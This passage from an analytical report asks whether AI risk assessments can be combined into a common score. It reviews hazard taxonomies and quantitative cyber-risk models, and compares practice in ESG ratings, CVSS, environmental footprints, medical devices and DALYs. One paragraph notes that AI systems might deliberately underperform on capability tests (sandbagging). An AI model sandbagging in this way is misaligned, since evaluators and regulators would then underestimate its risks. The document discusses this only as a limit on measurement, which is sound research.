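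The format also reduces double counting. For the rushed hiring software, the assessor would enter the poor training data as the source, the errors about older applicants as the hazard and the lost interviews as the effect, all in one row with one risk rating.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a more elaborate method. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace use probabilistic risk assessment to trace how an initial fault could lead to an accident and to estimate how likely that is. To adapt it to AI, the researchers sort hazards by "aspects" of a system and its surroundings. There are four main categories:

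- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as biology
- affordances, meaning the access and resources that let the system act
- impact domains, where the harm occurs

The taxonomy has five levels, from these broad categories down to individual hazards. The upper three are meant to be comprehensive. The lower two only give examples of hazards, and assessors must add others that apply to the system.

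Assessors take one aspect at a time and ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. They consider harms the system could cause by being very competent and by making mistakes. They can also work backwards from a harm. For the hiring software, an assessor could start from applicants' lost economic opportunities and ask which capabilities or forms of access could cause them.

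Wisakanto and colleagues let their categories overlap on purpose, so that assessors are less likely to overlook a hazard. *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*, the outline published by PRA for AI, lists privacy under both harm to individuals and harm to society. This duplication would give privacy extra weight in an average, but it doesn't affect the researchers' tool, which reports the highest risk level. Anyone who wanted a sum would need to merge the duplicates after identifying the hazards and before scoring them.

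### Would two teams find the same hazards?

A shared method makes results comparable only if different people who use it find much the same hazards. No published test seems to have had separate teams apply either method to the same AI system. Khlaaf illustrates hers with three sample hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues revised theirs after experts reviewed it and suggested calibration exercises for assessors, but they leave the study of consistency to future work. Lists have a similar gap, since Slattery and colleagues haven't tested whether outsiders would sort new risks into the MIT categories in the same way.

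There are reasons to expect different teams' lists to differ. Even for a single application, combining the main entries under Khlaaf's other four categories gives several thousand possibilities, and she encourages organisations to add more. No team could examine all of them closely, so each would have to choose which ones to focus on. Wisakanto and colleagues' assessors first judge how severe the harm from each route could be, then use that judgement to choose which routes to analyse. Their criteria for stopping depend on the aspect and the context. A procedure helps members of one team compare their reasons when they disagree about an estimate, but it doesn't reconcile lists made by separate teams.

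A test would be fairly easy to design. Suppose two teams each find 20 hazards in the hiring software, and 12 of these are the same. Together they have found 28 hazards, and they agree on 43% of them. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both teams missed. If they searched independently and every hazard was equally easy to find, the total would be about 20 × 20 / 12, or 33, so both teams would have missed about five. The true number is probably higher, because teams with the same method tend to look in the same places and some hazards are much harder to find than others. Which hazards the teams disagreed about would also matter. If both found the age gap and differed only over minor faults, their risk totals could still be close.

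### A short core with an open remainder

Another option is to require every assessor to cover a few core hazards and then use a method to look for others. The EU Code of Practice, for example, names four systemic risks and also expects providers to search for more. A buyer could compare any two systems on the core hazards, and assessments could still include newly discovered ones.

It would be natural to build the core from the risks that most lists already share. In the 65 documents that Slattery and colleagues had covered by 2025, five subdomains appeared in more than half:

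- unfair discrimination (63%)
- privacy (59%)
- cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (57%)
- lack of capability or robustness (56%)
- disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale (51%)

However, these figures measure how much attention a risk gets, and a neglected risk could be more serious. Lack of transparency appears in only 33% of the documents, so it would fall into the remainder. The two hiring tools would then tie on the core dimensions that apply to them, and the employer would no longer see Tool B's worst score.

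Assessors can also agree on a risk category but disagree about which hazards belong in it. For cyberattacks, they can start from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Jackson and colleagues say that no equivalent exists for the other three systemic risks in the EU Code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Two assessors could therefore both report on loss of control after examining quite different scenarios.

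Hazards outside the core list create an incentive problem. If they count towards the total, an assessor who finds eight of them will give a system a worse score than one who stops after three, and developers will prefer the less thorough assessor. If they don't count, developers can neglect them. It seems better to leave them out of the core total but let any sufficiently serious one block approval. Assessors would still need to agree on what is serious enough, but not on how much weight to give each extra hazard.

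If assessors find no further hazards, that could still mean either that the system is safe or that nobody looked very hard. Assessors could help readers tell which by reporting how they searched. Wisakanto and colleagues, for example, give every assessment a code that records the depth and version of the protocol used and whether the assessors worked alone or as a team.

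## Can each risk be estimated well enough to be added?

Most of the disputes over scores, weights and lists would disappear if assessors could express every risk as a probability distribution over the same kind of loss. Suppose an assessor had a separate distribution, in euros, for a year's losses from the hiring software's unfair rejections, from leaks and from tampering. Nobody would need to choose weights, since a euro lost to a leak counts the same as a euro lost to tampering. If the expected losses were €5,000, €8,000 and €2,000, the total would be €15,000, and any two assessors with the same estimates would get the same total.

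This is the best argument for a common scheme. But even if people accepted the unit, someone would still have to produce the distributions.

### From scenarios to a distribution

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps for modeling AI risks quantitatively. A companion study by largely the same team, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the steps to nine kinds of cyberattack.

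The modellers first choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. This gives 560 combinations in their example, of which they keep nine that are plausible, common in past records or likely to change with AI. One is a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. A gang of about ten people breaks in through a flaw in a public-facing system, copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands payment.

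Next, they split the scenario into factors that an expert could estimate:

expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities of completing each stage of the attack, because the gang has to complete them all. Each probability is for a gang that has completed the previous stages.

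The third step is to estimate a baseline, the risk from attackers who get no real help from AI. Even this takes a lot of guesswork. To count the attackers, the modellers assumed that about 700 gangs and individuals rent ransomware from its developers. They then estimated what share are ten-person gangs, what share of those attack companies of this size, and so on, which left about 10 gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. Three rough calculations of each gang's yearly attempts gave 150, 350 and 400, and the modellers settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

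The most likely probabilities for the eight stages, from breaking in to copying the data out, run from 50% to 90% and multiply to about 8%. With 2,000 attempts a year, that would mean about 160 thefts. But the low ends of the eight ranges multiply to 0.2%, and the high ends to 47%. All eight estimates are unlikely to be too low at once, so the real uncertainty should be narrower than 0.2% to 47%, unless the same mistake affects all of them.

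To add AI to the scenario, the modellers needed an indicator of what an AI system can do, so they used two benchmarks. Cybench is a set of 40 tasks in the style of hacking contests, and BountyBench tests whether a model can find, exploit or fix real software flaws.

In the fifth step, experts use benchmark results to estimate the factors in the scenario. For example, they estimate how likely a gang would be to break in if a given task were the hardest its AI could solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. The ransomware scenario had ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, so each of the nine experts had to make 50 estimates per round. That was too much work to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the modellers had a language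 model play five invented security experts instead.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of yearly losses. Each repetition uses only one expert's ranges because an expert who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the rest, and mixing experts would hide this.

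The resulting distribution shows how unsure the experts are about the expected annual loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. An expert could be certain that the expected annual loss is €1 million without knowing whether next year will bring no loss or a loss of €100 million. Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve would give the chance of a €100 million year, but this distribution doesn't. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of exceeding a given loss.

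### What the models have found

In seven of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI available in late 2025 increased the expected loss. The two exceptions were espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might get in these attackers' way, but part of the decrease comes from how they stated their uncertainty. The modellers calculate the mean of a factor such as the number of attackers like this:

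mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

With a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 40, the mean is 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to 8 to 12, the mean falls to 10, which lowers the estimated risk by about a quarter.

Human and simulated experts both estimated the increase in risk in the ransomware scenario. The humans' estimates were higher, in some cases more than ten times as high. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

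Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, give a total in dollars. They start with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview (April 2026) would add about $68 billion a year. The added cost scales with the baseline, so the interval implies a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion. Even this range is too narrow, because it leaves out the uncertainty in the other inputs, many of which are the researchers' own judgements. They haven't yet run a simulation to combine the uncertainties.

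They compare the result with $1 billion in damage, a figure from California's law on catastrophic AI risks. The whole interval is above $1 billion, and would still be if AI-assisted defence prevented three quarters of the added harm from simple attacks such as phishing, which would lower the central estimate to about $31 billion. So a very imprecise estimate can still show which side of a threshold a risk is on, if the assumptions behind it are roughly right. The comparison is inexact because the law's figure applies to a single incident, while the $68 billion is a yearly total of mostly small incidents. Gil Gasiola and colleagues found a similar ambiguity over which event a probability refers to.

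Imprecision does more damage when the assessor adds different kinds of loss. Take two invented AI models. Model A adds $68 billion of cybercrime, while Model B adds half as much cybercrime and $20 billion of some unrelated harm:

| Cybercrime baseline | Model A | Model B | Less risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $68 billion | $34 billion + $20 billion = $54 billion | B |
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | $6.8 billion + $20 billion = $26.8 billion | A |

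On cybercrime alone, B is less risky whatever the baseline, because an error in the baseline affects both models equally. When the other harm is added, the ranking depends on a figure that nobody knows to within a factor of five.

### Broad bands and a maximum

Wisakanto and colleagues, who adapted probabilistic risk assessment to AI, don't think anyone can estimate precise probabilities for new or very rare AI harms. Their assessors place each risk in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. Severity runs from marginal to globally catastrophic, and defined odds separate the bands for likelihood. A matrix then combines the two into one of ten risk levels. Murray and colleagues summarise the likelihood calculation as:

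P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If an assessor puts these at 80%, 10% and 2%, the product is 0.16%. Another assessor who doubles the last two gets 0.64%. The second figure is four times the first, but both would fall in a band from 0.1% to 1%. Bands don't remove such disagreements, and two assessors with nearly equal estimates can land in different bands if a boundary falls between them.

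The assessors also trace how harm could spread from a feature of the system to its first effects and then through society. They include anything that could amplify the harm, such as attackers who learn to exploit the system. In the hiring case, a leak of applicants' records might first cost the employer money. Criminals could then use the records to impersonate applicants, and banks might respond by refusing real customers. An assessor who considered only the employer's costs would put the leak in too low a severity band.

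Because the tool reports the highest risk level rather than a sum, overlaps between its hazard categories don't inflate the result. The maximum is also close to the sum when one risk dominates. For example, if a system has one risk with an expected loss of €10 million a year and three with €1 million each, the sum is €13 million, which is barely distinguishable from €10 million on a scale where each band is ten times the one below. But the maximum understates the total when there are many similar risks, because ten risks of €1 million each add up to €10 million, a full band above any one of them.

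### Risks that occur together

A maximum also spares the assessor from working out whether harms tend to coincide. Anyone who wants the chance of a bad year has to do so. If two harms each have a 10% chance of occurring in a year, their combined risk could look like any of these:

| Relationship | Chance of at least one | Chance of both | Expected number of harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never occur together | 20% | 0% | 0.2 |
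| They are independent | 19% | 1% | 0.2 |
| They always occur together | 10% | 10% | 0.2 |

The last column is the same in every row, which is why expected losses always add up correctly. But the chance of suffering both harms ranges from zero to 10%. Someone who could survive either harm but not both would care far more about this chance than about the expected number of harms.

Shared causes make this much worse for AI, because many products can run on one model. Suppose 1,000 employers each use a different hiring product, and each has a 1% chance a year of a failure that costs €100,000. The expected total loss is €1 million a year. If the failures are independent, there will be about ten in a typical year, and the chance of losing more than €2 million is below 0.2%. If every failure comes from a flaw in a model that all the products share, they will all fail together, with a 1% chance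 each year of losing €100 million. An insurer that set aside €2 million would almost always have enough if the failures were independent, but the first shared failure would ruin it.

Even if only a tenth of each product's risk came from the flaw in the shared model, there would still be a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing €100 million. An assessor who examined one product could report its 1% risk correctly and have no reason to notice the other 999 products.

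*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) also points out that attacks can cascade across connected systems, so a model of one system's risk has to allow for damage to other systems. Anterola and colleagues add up their types of attack as if they were separate, but acknowledge that passwords stolen in one attack can be used to start another. They suggest that a better model would use a tree or graph of the links between attacks.

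Dependence between factors can distort even the expected loss, because the modellers multiply factors as well as adding risks. Suppose AI is equally likely to be of little use or great use to ransomware gangs, and each gang tries one attack. If AI is of little use, there are 10 gangs, each with a 5% chance of success. If it is of great use, there are 30 gangs, each with a 15% chance. Multiplying the average number of gangs (20) by the average chance of success (10%) gives 2 expected successes, but the correct figure is 2.5, the average of 0.5 and 4.5. Murray and colleagues would expect more attackers when success is more likely, but say they don't yet model this link.

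Their method can represent a shared cause if the modellers know what it is. They add it to the network as a common parent of the factors it affects. For example, a more skilled attacker then has better odds at several stages. Statistical tools called copulas can link factors whose common cause is unknown, but the team left these tools out for simplicity.

The estimates could all be too low for the same reason, because every model relies on tests to reveal what an AI system can do. If testers don't try hard enough, or the system deliberately underperforms (known as sandbagging), every risk that depends on those tests will look too small. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh any other factor if they included it. Adding more scenarios wouldn't correct the error, because each new one would rely on the same tests.

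### Rare events, weak indicators and changing systems

Critics can fairly ask how anyone could estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Ten years without an event rules out only quite high probabilities, since even an event with a 26% chance of occurring each year has about a 5% chance of not occurring in that time. Murray and colleagues accept that the recent lack of biological attacks sets an upper limit on the baseline risk, but this limit doesn't show how much AI adds. They also concede that their method probably underestimates risks in which rare catastrophes cause most of the harm, and they recommend modelling those separately. They think entirely new kinds of attack make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That is a reasonable defence of a one-year forecast, but a weak defence of a verdict that people will rely on for longer.

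Where data are missing, modellers rely on experts' judgement, and experts disagree. Murray and colleagues found much more disagreement about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. One expert estimated the number of attackers with AI at a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. The modellers reply that giving numbers at least lets people see exactly where they disagree. To test whether a reviewer would notice bad figures, they also falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one person, and spotting a false figure is easier than supplying a true one. Even experts who agree can be wrong, since those who read the same reports can make the same mistake.

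The benchmarks are another weak point. No data connect a Cybench score to the success of real criminals, so that link rests entirely on judgement. Phishing showed the largest increase of the nine scenarios at late-2025 capabilities, yet neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive people, which Murray and colleagues list as a limitation. They chose benchmarks because these are cheap and easy to repeat, whereas experiments that compare people with and without AI help are expensive and go out of date with each new model. They hope to predict the results of some such experiments, which would test their method much better than more agreement among experts would.

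Benchmarks go out of date too. The AI that Murray and colleagues took as the state of the art in late 2025 solved 55% of Cybench. By July 2026 the top score was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the benchmark because it could no longer separate the best models. They preferred a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. No model they list from before April 2026 completed it, and then Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. Models also do better when testers let them run for longer.

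AI systems can also change after an assessment. Engineers can combine the failure rates of a power grid's parts because the parts are separate and obey fixed physical laws, whereas Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing modern AI to assessing a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. Murray and colleagues partly address this problem by having experts estimate risk for a range of benchmark results. An assessor can then test a new version and look up the corresponding risk without consulting the experts again. However, that risk estimate holds only if attackers and defenders behave as they did before. Murray and colleagues left improvements in defence out of their cyber models, and they note that ransom payments can vary wildly from year to year.

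### Which risks have usable loss data

Cyberattacks have the best data of the AI risks discussed here, but even that is patchy. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024, based on 859,532 complaints. The $500 billion estimate is thirty times as high, partly because it covers the whole world, unreported crime and spending on defence. Victims often keep attacks quiet, and hardly anyone records failed attacks, which modellers need to calculate success rates.

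Insurance claims can be used to estimate roughly what an incident costs. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) uses a median of $48,000 from 2,003 claims by small and medium-sized businesses, and $1 million from 78 claims by large organisations. Both figures come from a 2019 study, which recommends medians because a few enormous losses distort the average. But estimating a total requires the average. If 99 incidents cost $48,000 each and one costs $10 million, multiplying the median by 100 gives $4.8 million, while the actual total is almost $14.8 million. For safety-critical systems, the paper had no comparable claims data and used a single event, the 2017 WannaCry attack, which cost Britain's National Health Service about £92 million.

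These figures measure losses from cyberattacks in general. Murray and colleagues found few data on losses that anyone could trace directly to AI, so the share that AI adds still comes from experts' estimates. Other risks have less to start from:

| Risk | Loss data in 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Usable for attacks in general | AI's share of the losses |
| Leaks of personal data | Usable for companies' costs | Harm to the people whose data leaked |
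| Biological attacks | Too few for an estimate | Past attacks, and tests of the physical stages |
| Loss of control over AI | No baseline | The harm has no equivalent without AI |
| Discrimination | Mostly gaps between groups, not losses | How often a gap changes someone's life, and how badly |

Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their method to biological attacks but concluded that the evidence was too limited to produce a figure. Most tests cover what a model knows about planning an attack, and there are no agreed tests of how much AI helps with producing or spreading a pathogen. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) sorts biological AI capabilities into risk tiers, but it describes the tiers as a guide for governance, not a validated score, so an assessor couldn't convert a tier into an expected number of deaths.

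Murray and colleagues believe their method would also work for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, though they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. They make no such claim for bias or effects on jobs. An assessor of the hiring tools could therefore roughly estimate the cost of a data leak, but would have to guess the cost of Tool A's age gap. Leaving the gap out of the total would make Tool A look safer than it is, and including it would make the total depend mainly on the guess.

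## Have other fields agreed on a common scheme?

People in other fields have also had to combine harms they could barely measure or compare. In some fields they agreed on a formula, in others they agreed only on a procedure, and in the rest they are still arguing.

### Sustainability ratings

Rating agencies score companies on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, and investors use the scores to decide what to buy. Each agency chooses what to count and how to combine it, and nobody has imposed a common rule.

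*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. For governance alone, the average was 0.30. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99 when the letter grades are converted to whole numbers.

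To find out why the agencies disagreed, the researchers sorted 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category. They then split the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | Share | ESG example | Equivalent for the hiring tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 38% | Only one agency counts lobbying | Only one assessor counts transparency |
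| Measurement | 56% | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | One assessor judges fairness by the gap in selection rates, another by complaints |
| Weights | 6% | One agency gives labour practices more weight | One assessor gives fairness 35%, another 45% |

The split between scope and measurement depends partly on how the researchers drew the categories. If they had matched only identical indicators, the agencies would have had nothing in common and all the disagreement would have counted as scope. A different statistical method made scope as important as measurement, but weights accounted for little of the disagreement either way.

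This suggests that shared weights alone may not make AI assessors agree. Two assessors could use the same weights for hiring and still get very different totals because they ran different tests or treated missing evidence differently. Some ESG agencies, for example, never give a good score to a company that leaves the relevant question blank, however well it actually performs.

Still, 6% may understate how much weights would matter for AI. Berg and colleagues found a halo effect, in which an agency that scores a company well in one category tends to score it well in the others. Weights matter little when scores are even, since a tool that gets a 3 on every dimension averages 3 under any weights. The two hiring tools have uneven scores, so their ranking depends on the weights.

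Berg and colleagues want regulators to standardise what companies disclose and to make rating agencies map their data to a common list of categories, but let the agencies choose their own methods. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising the ratings themselves, because this "would set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate. AI developers could likewise tune their systems to a fixed set of tests. Without a standard, however, a company that improves its labour practices can't be sure that its ratings will improve, so it has less reason to improve them.

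### Software vulnerabilities

Security teams have come much closer to a common scheme. They have too many software flaws to fix at once (29,004 new ones entered the main public list in 2024), so they need a way to decide which to fix first. The most widely used scheme is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security response teams, owns CVSS and lets anyone use it for free. FIRST can't force anyone to adopt it, but other organisations can, as the payment card industry did in 2007 when it began to require merchants to show that none of their systems had a flaw scoring 4.0 or more.

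*Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the formula for version 3.1. If a flaw affects only the component that contains it, the calculation is:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

exploitability = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place

*C*, *I* and *A* stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss or 0.56 for a high one. The other four terms cover where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what access rights it needs and whether a user has to take part. A flaw with no impact scores 0, and no score can exceed 10.

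Suppose anyone on the internet can easily exploit a flaw without logging in or tricking a user. Its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. If the flaw exposes all the data but does no other damage, its impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60, and its score is 7.5. If the attacker can also alter the data, the score rises to 9.1, and if they can shut the system down as well, it rises to 9.8.

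The formula treats a complete leak and a complete outage as equally bad, so it sets how much one kind of loss counts relative to another. It also adds impact to exploitability, whereas expected damage is calculated by multiplying damage by its probability. A flaw that does the maximum damage still scores 6.0 even if the attacker needs physical access, high-level access rights, a complex attack and a user's help.

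*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) cites critics who say the formula is not "empirically or theoretically justified". For flaws that affect other components, the formula includes a term raised to the fifteenth power. NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation* tested the formula against the opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS. The scores differed by an average of 0.13 points, and at most 0.40, from the closest set that fully matched those opinions. The formula therefore reflects the experts' opinions quite well, but this doesn't show that those opinions are right. NIST asked readers to suggest data that could serve as ground truth.

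### How version 4 replaced the formula

For version 4, released in November 2023, FIRST replaced the equation with a ranking. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that there are about 15 million combinations of answers, far too many for experts to compare. The developers sorted the combinations into 270 groups of similar severity and asked experts which of two groups was worse. They then used the experts' judgments to rank the groups with the Elo system, which ranks chess players from their match results.

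Five members of the committee then marked where they thought "low", "medium", "high" and "critical" should begin and end, and the developers averaged their answers. Finally, the developers spread the groups in each band across that band's range of scores. To use version 4, an assessor answers the questions, looks up the score for the resulting group and adjusts it slightly for differences within the group.

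This method needs no weights because the experts compare whole combinations. They can also account for interactions, such as when a second kind of damage matters less once the first has occurred. An AI scheme could use the same method. Four dimensions with five grades each give only 625 possible profiles, so a panel could decide directly whether Tool A's (2, 5, 2, 2) is worse than Tool B's (3, 3, 3, 4). With twelve dimensions of three grades each, as in ARC, the panel would face 531,441 profiles and would first have to agree on how to group them.

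The scores are still ordinal. A large gap in Elo points means that experts nearly always agree on which group is worse, but they may all think it is only very slightly worse. Averaging version 4 scores would therefore be no safer than averaging grades.

### Severity mistaken for risk

Public databases usually publish base scores, which leave out whether attackers are using a flaw and how much the affected system matters to its owner. FIRST stresses that the base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. Users are supposed to add the missing information, but *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* reports that companies often use the base score as a risk rating. It also cites the criticism that CVSS ignores danger to human life, which matters for flaws in medical devices. CVSS version 4 lets assessors record a threat to safety, but this doesn't change the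 base score.

CVSS is widely used, but people have still created rival systems. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied four scoring systems to 600 flaws in Microsoft products and found very little agreement. Some disagreement was to be expected because the systems measure different things. CVSS rates severity, another system recommends how urgently to act, and a third, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days.

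The researchers could also check the scores against a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. CVSS tended to give these flaws higher scores. The researchers thought EPSS did badly because it had given fewer than 20% of them a probability of exploitation above 50% beforehand. That test is harsh, because even a perfect forecaster could fail it. If 1,000 flaws each had a 10% chance of exploitation, the forecaster would give each one 10%, and attackers would exploit about 100 of them. But the catalogue at least gives people data for this argument.

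### Environmental footprints

A life-cycle assessment measures a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. It gives separate results for categories such as climate change, water use and land use, and the analyst, like the AI assessor, has to decide whether to add them up.

The international standard, ISO 14044, makes weighting optional and forbids it in studies that support public claims that one product is better than a competitor. Such studies must compare the products one category at a time. The standard treats weights as value choices with no scientific basis. If a paper bag uses less fossil fuel than a plastic one but more water, its maker can't use weights to claim publicly that the paper bag is better overall.

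The European Union took the opposite approach for its Product Environmental Footprint, which combines 16 impact categories into a single score. Sala, Cerutti and Pant, researchers at the European Commission, developed the weights in *Development of a weighting approach for the Environmental Footprint* (2018). Climate change gets 21.06% of the total weight, particulate matter 8.96% and water use 8.51%, according to *Environmental impact categories*, an online reference table. In 2021 the Commission recommended the footprint method to companies and governments.

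Before applying the weights, the analyst divides each impact by the world average per person, which is 8,100 kg a year for greenhouse gases and 11,500 cubic metres for water (adjusted for scarcity). The averages and weights together set an exchange rate between impacts, so emitting 81 kg of carbon dioxide, or 1% of the average, counts as much as using about 285 cubic metres of water. If average emissions doubled and the Commission updated the figure, the same 81 kg would count for half as much, although it would do no less damage.

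The European Commission also adjusts the weights with "robustness factors", which account for uncertainty in the data and methods for each impact. This gives a harm less weight when it is hard to measure, though it is reasonable to be wary of poor data. Suppose an AI scheme considered fairness and security equally important but gave the fairness tests half the robustness factor of the security tests. Security would then count for twice as much as fairness, and Tool A's age gap would matter less because nobody had studied it properly.

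Critics also object to how the Commission used panels. *PEF weighed and found wanting* quotes the life-cycle specialist Mark Goedkoop, who complained that asking a panel to link emissions to their eventual damage would "replace science by the verdict of panellist". Under Morton's division of labour, experts would estimate how much an emission harms people's health, and the panel would decide only how much health matters compared with ecosystems.

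The EU's decision hasn't settled the matter for the whole field. For a UN-backed project, Askham, Arendt and colleagues (2026) reviewed weighting methods to work out which ones suit which applications. That aim suggests that specialists don't expect one set of weights to serve every purpose.

### Medical devices

Medical device makers have agreed on a procedure but not on a formula. BSI's *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971* explains that, under the standard, they must weigh a device's overall residual risk against the device's benefits. Each manufacturer chooses its own method and criteria for acceptability, and must write both into its risk management plan.

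The method could be to gather data and literature on similar devices, or to ask experts from different disciplines who know how people use the device. BSI says that documenting the method and criteria ensures an objective evaluation. That seems too strong, because a written plan makes it harder for a manufacturer to relax its criteria after seeing the results but doesn't stop it from choosing lax ones to begin with. So two manufacturers could both follow the standard and reach different verdicts on the same device.

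European law limits this freedom somewhat. It requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, which BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* interprets as adding controls until further ones would not reduce the risk or would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. This rule sets a stopping point but doesn't produce a score, so a hospital can't look up whether one manufacturer's pump has a lower overall residual risk than another's.

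An open method suits devices whose benefits differ greatly. Patients might reasonably accept a serious risk from an artificial heart that they would never accept from a thermometer, so a single limit on total risk would be wrong for one of these devices.

### The burden of disease

Health researchers worldwide use a formula called the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). It measures lost years of healthy life, a unit that covers illness well but most other AI harms badly. Researchers developed it for a 1993 World Bank report so that the bank could compare health across countries. They multiply the years people live in poor health by a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death), then add the years people lose by dying early.

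Ten health experts produced the first large set of weights by evaluating 483 conditions, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. Critics questioned whether such a small group could speak for everyone. They also objected to the "person trade-off", a method in which people choose between health programmes that help different groups. In one version, people had to choose between extending the lives of healthy people and those of people with a disability. Critics said this assumed disabled people's lives were worth less.

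Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, asked the public instead of experts. They surveyed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 online. Each person read short descriptions of two people's health and said who was healthier. The researchers used these answers to estimate weights for 220 conditions.

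They found more agreement than many had expected. Each survey's results correlated with the pooled results at 0.9 or higher, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. By contrast, Carroll and colleagues found large differences between countries when they asked about AI principles. Salomon and colleagues suggest that people agreed partly because the survey asked only about health, not about how well someone's life was going. A broken leg harms someone's health about equally everywhere, but how much it harms their life depends on their job, their family and whether they have insurance.

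However, asking who is healthier gives only the order of the conditions and the relative distances between them. To place the conditions on a scale where 1 is as bad as death, the researchers asked people to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent disease. They asked these questions only in the online survey, whose participants chose to take part and were highly educated. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people in different countries weigh death against illness similarly, and this is the comparison people are most likely to dispute.

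The new method also changed some weights enormously:

| Condition | Earlier weight | 2010 weight | 2013 weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness | 0.60 | 0.195 | |
| Untreated epilepsy | 0.15 | 0.42 | |
| Infertility | 0.18 | 0.01 | |
| Complete hearing loss | | 0.033 | 0.215 |
| Treated spinal injury below the neck | | 0.047 | 0.296 |

Under the earlier weights, 1,000 people who were blind for a year lost 600 healthy years, four times as many as 1,000 people with untreated epilepsy. Under the 2010 weights, the people with epilepsy lost more than twice as many as the blind people. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (2015) reports that the last two rows changed because the researchers revised the descriptions. If rewording a description of at most a few dozen words can multiply the weight for deafness by more than six, the results of an AI survey that asks people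 to weigh "slight" bias against "strong" privacy will probably depend heavily on wording too.

High correlations can also hide large disagreements. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* repeated the survey with 37,318 people in Japan. Its weights correlated highly with the global ones, but 55 of 226 differed by more than a factor of two. The Netherlands has also derived its own weights, but the global study still applies one set everywhere.

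The objection about disabled people's lives depends on how governments use the figures. Measuring the burden of multiple sclerosis doesn't imply anything about what a patient's life is worth. But severe multiple sclerosis has a weight of 0.71, so a health ministry that ranked treatments by healthy years gained would count an extra year of life with the severe form as only 0.29 of a year. Better surveys can't answer this objection, because it would apply even if everyone agreed on the weights.

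### What agreement seems to depend on

Four conditions might explain why some fields adopted a common numerical rule and others didn't:

| Field | Narrow domain | One kind of harm | Body with authority | Feedback from real losses | Common numerical rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainability ratings | No | No | No | No single outcome to check | No |
| Software flaws | Yes | Nearly: damage to data and systems | Partly: others require the scores | Partly: known attacks | Yes |
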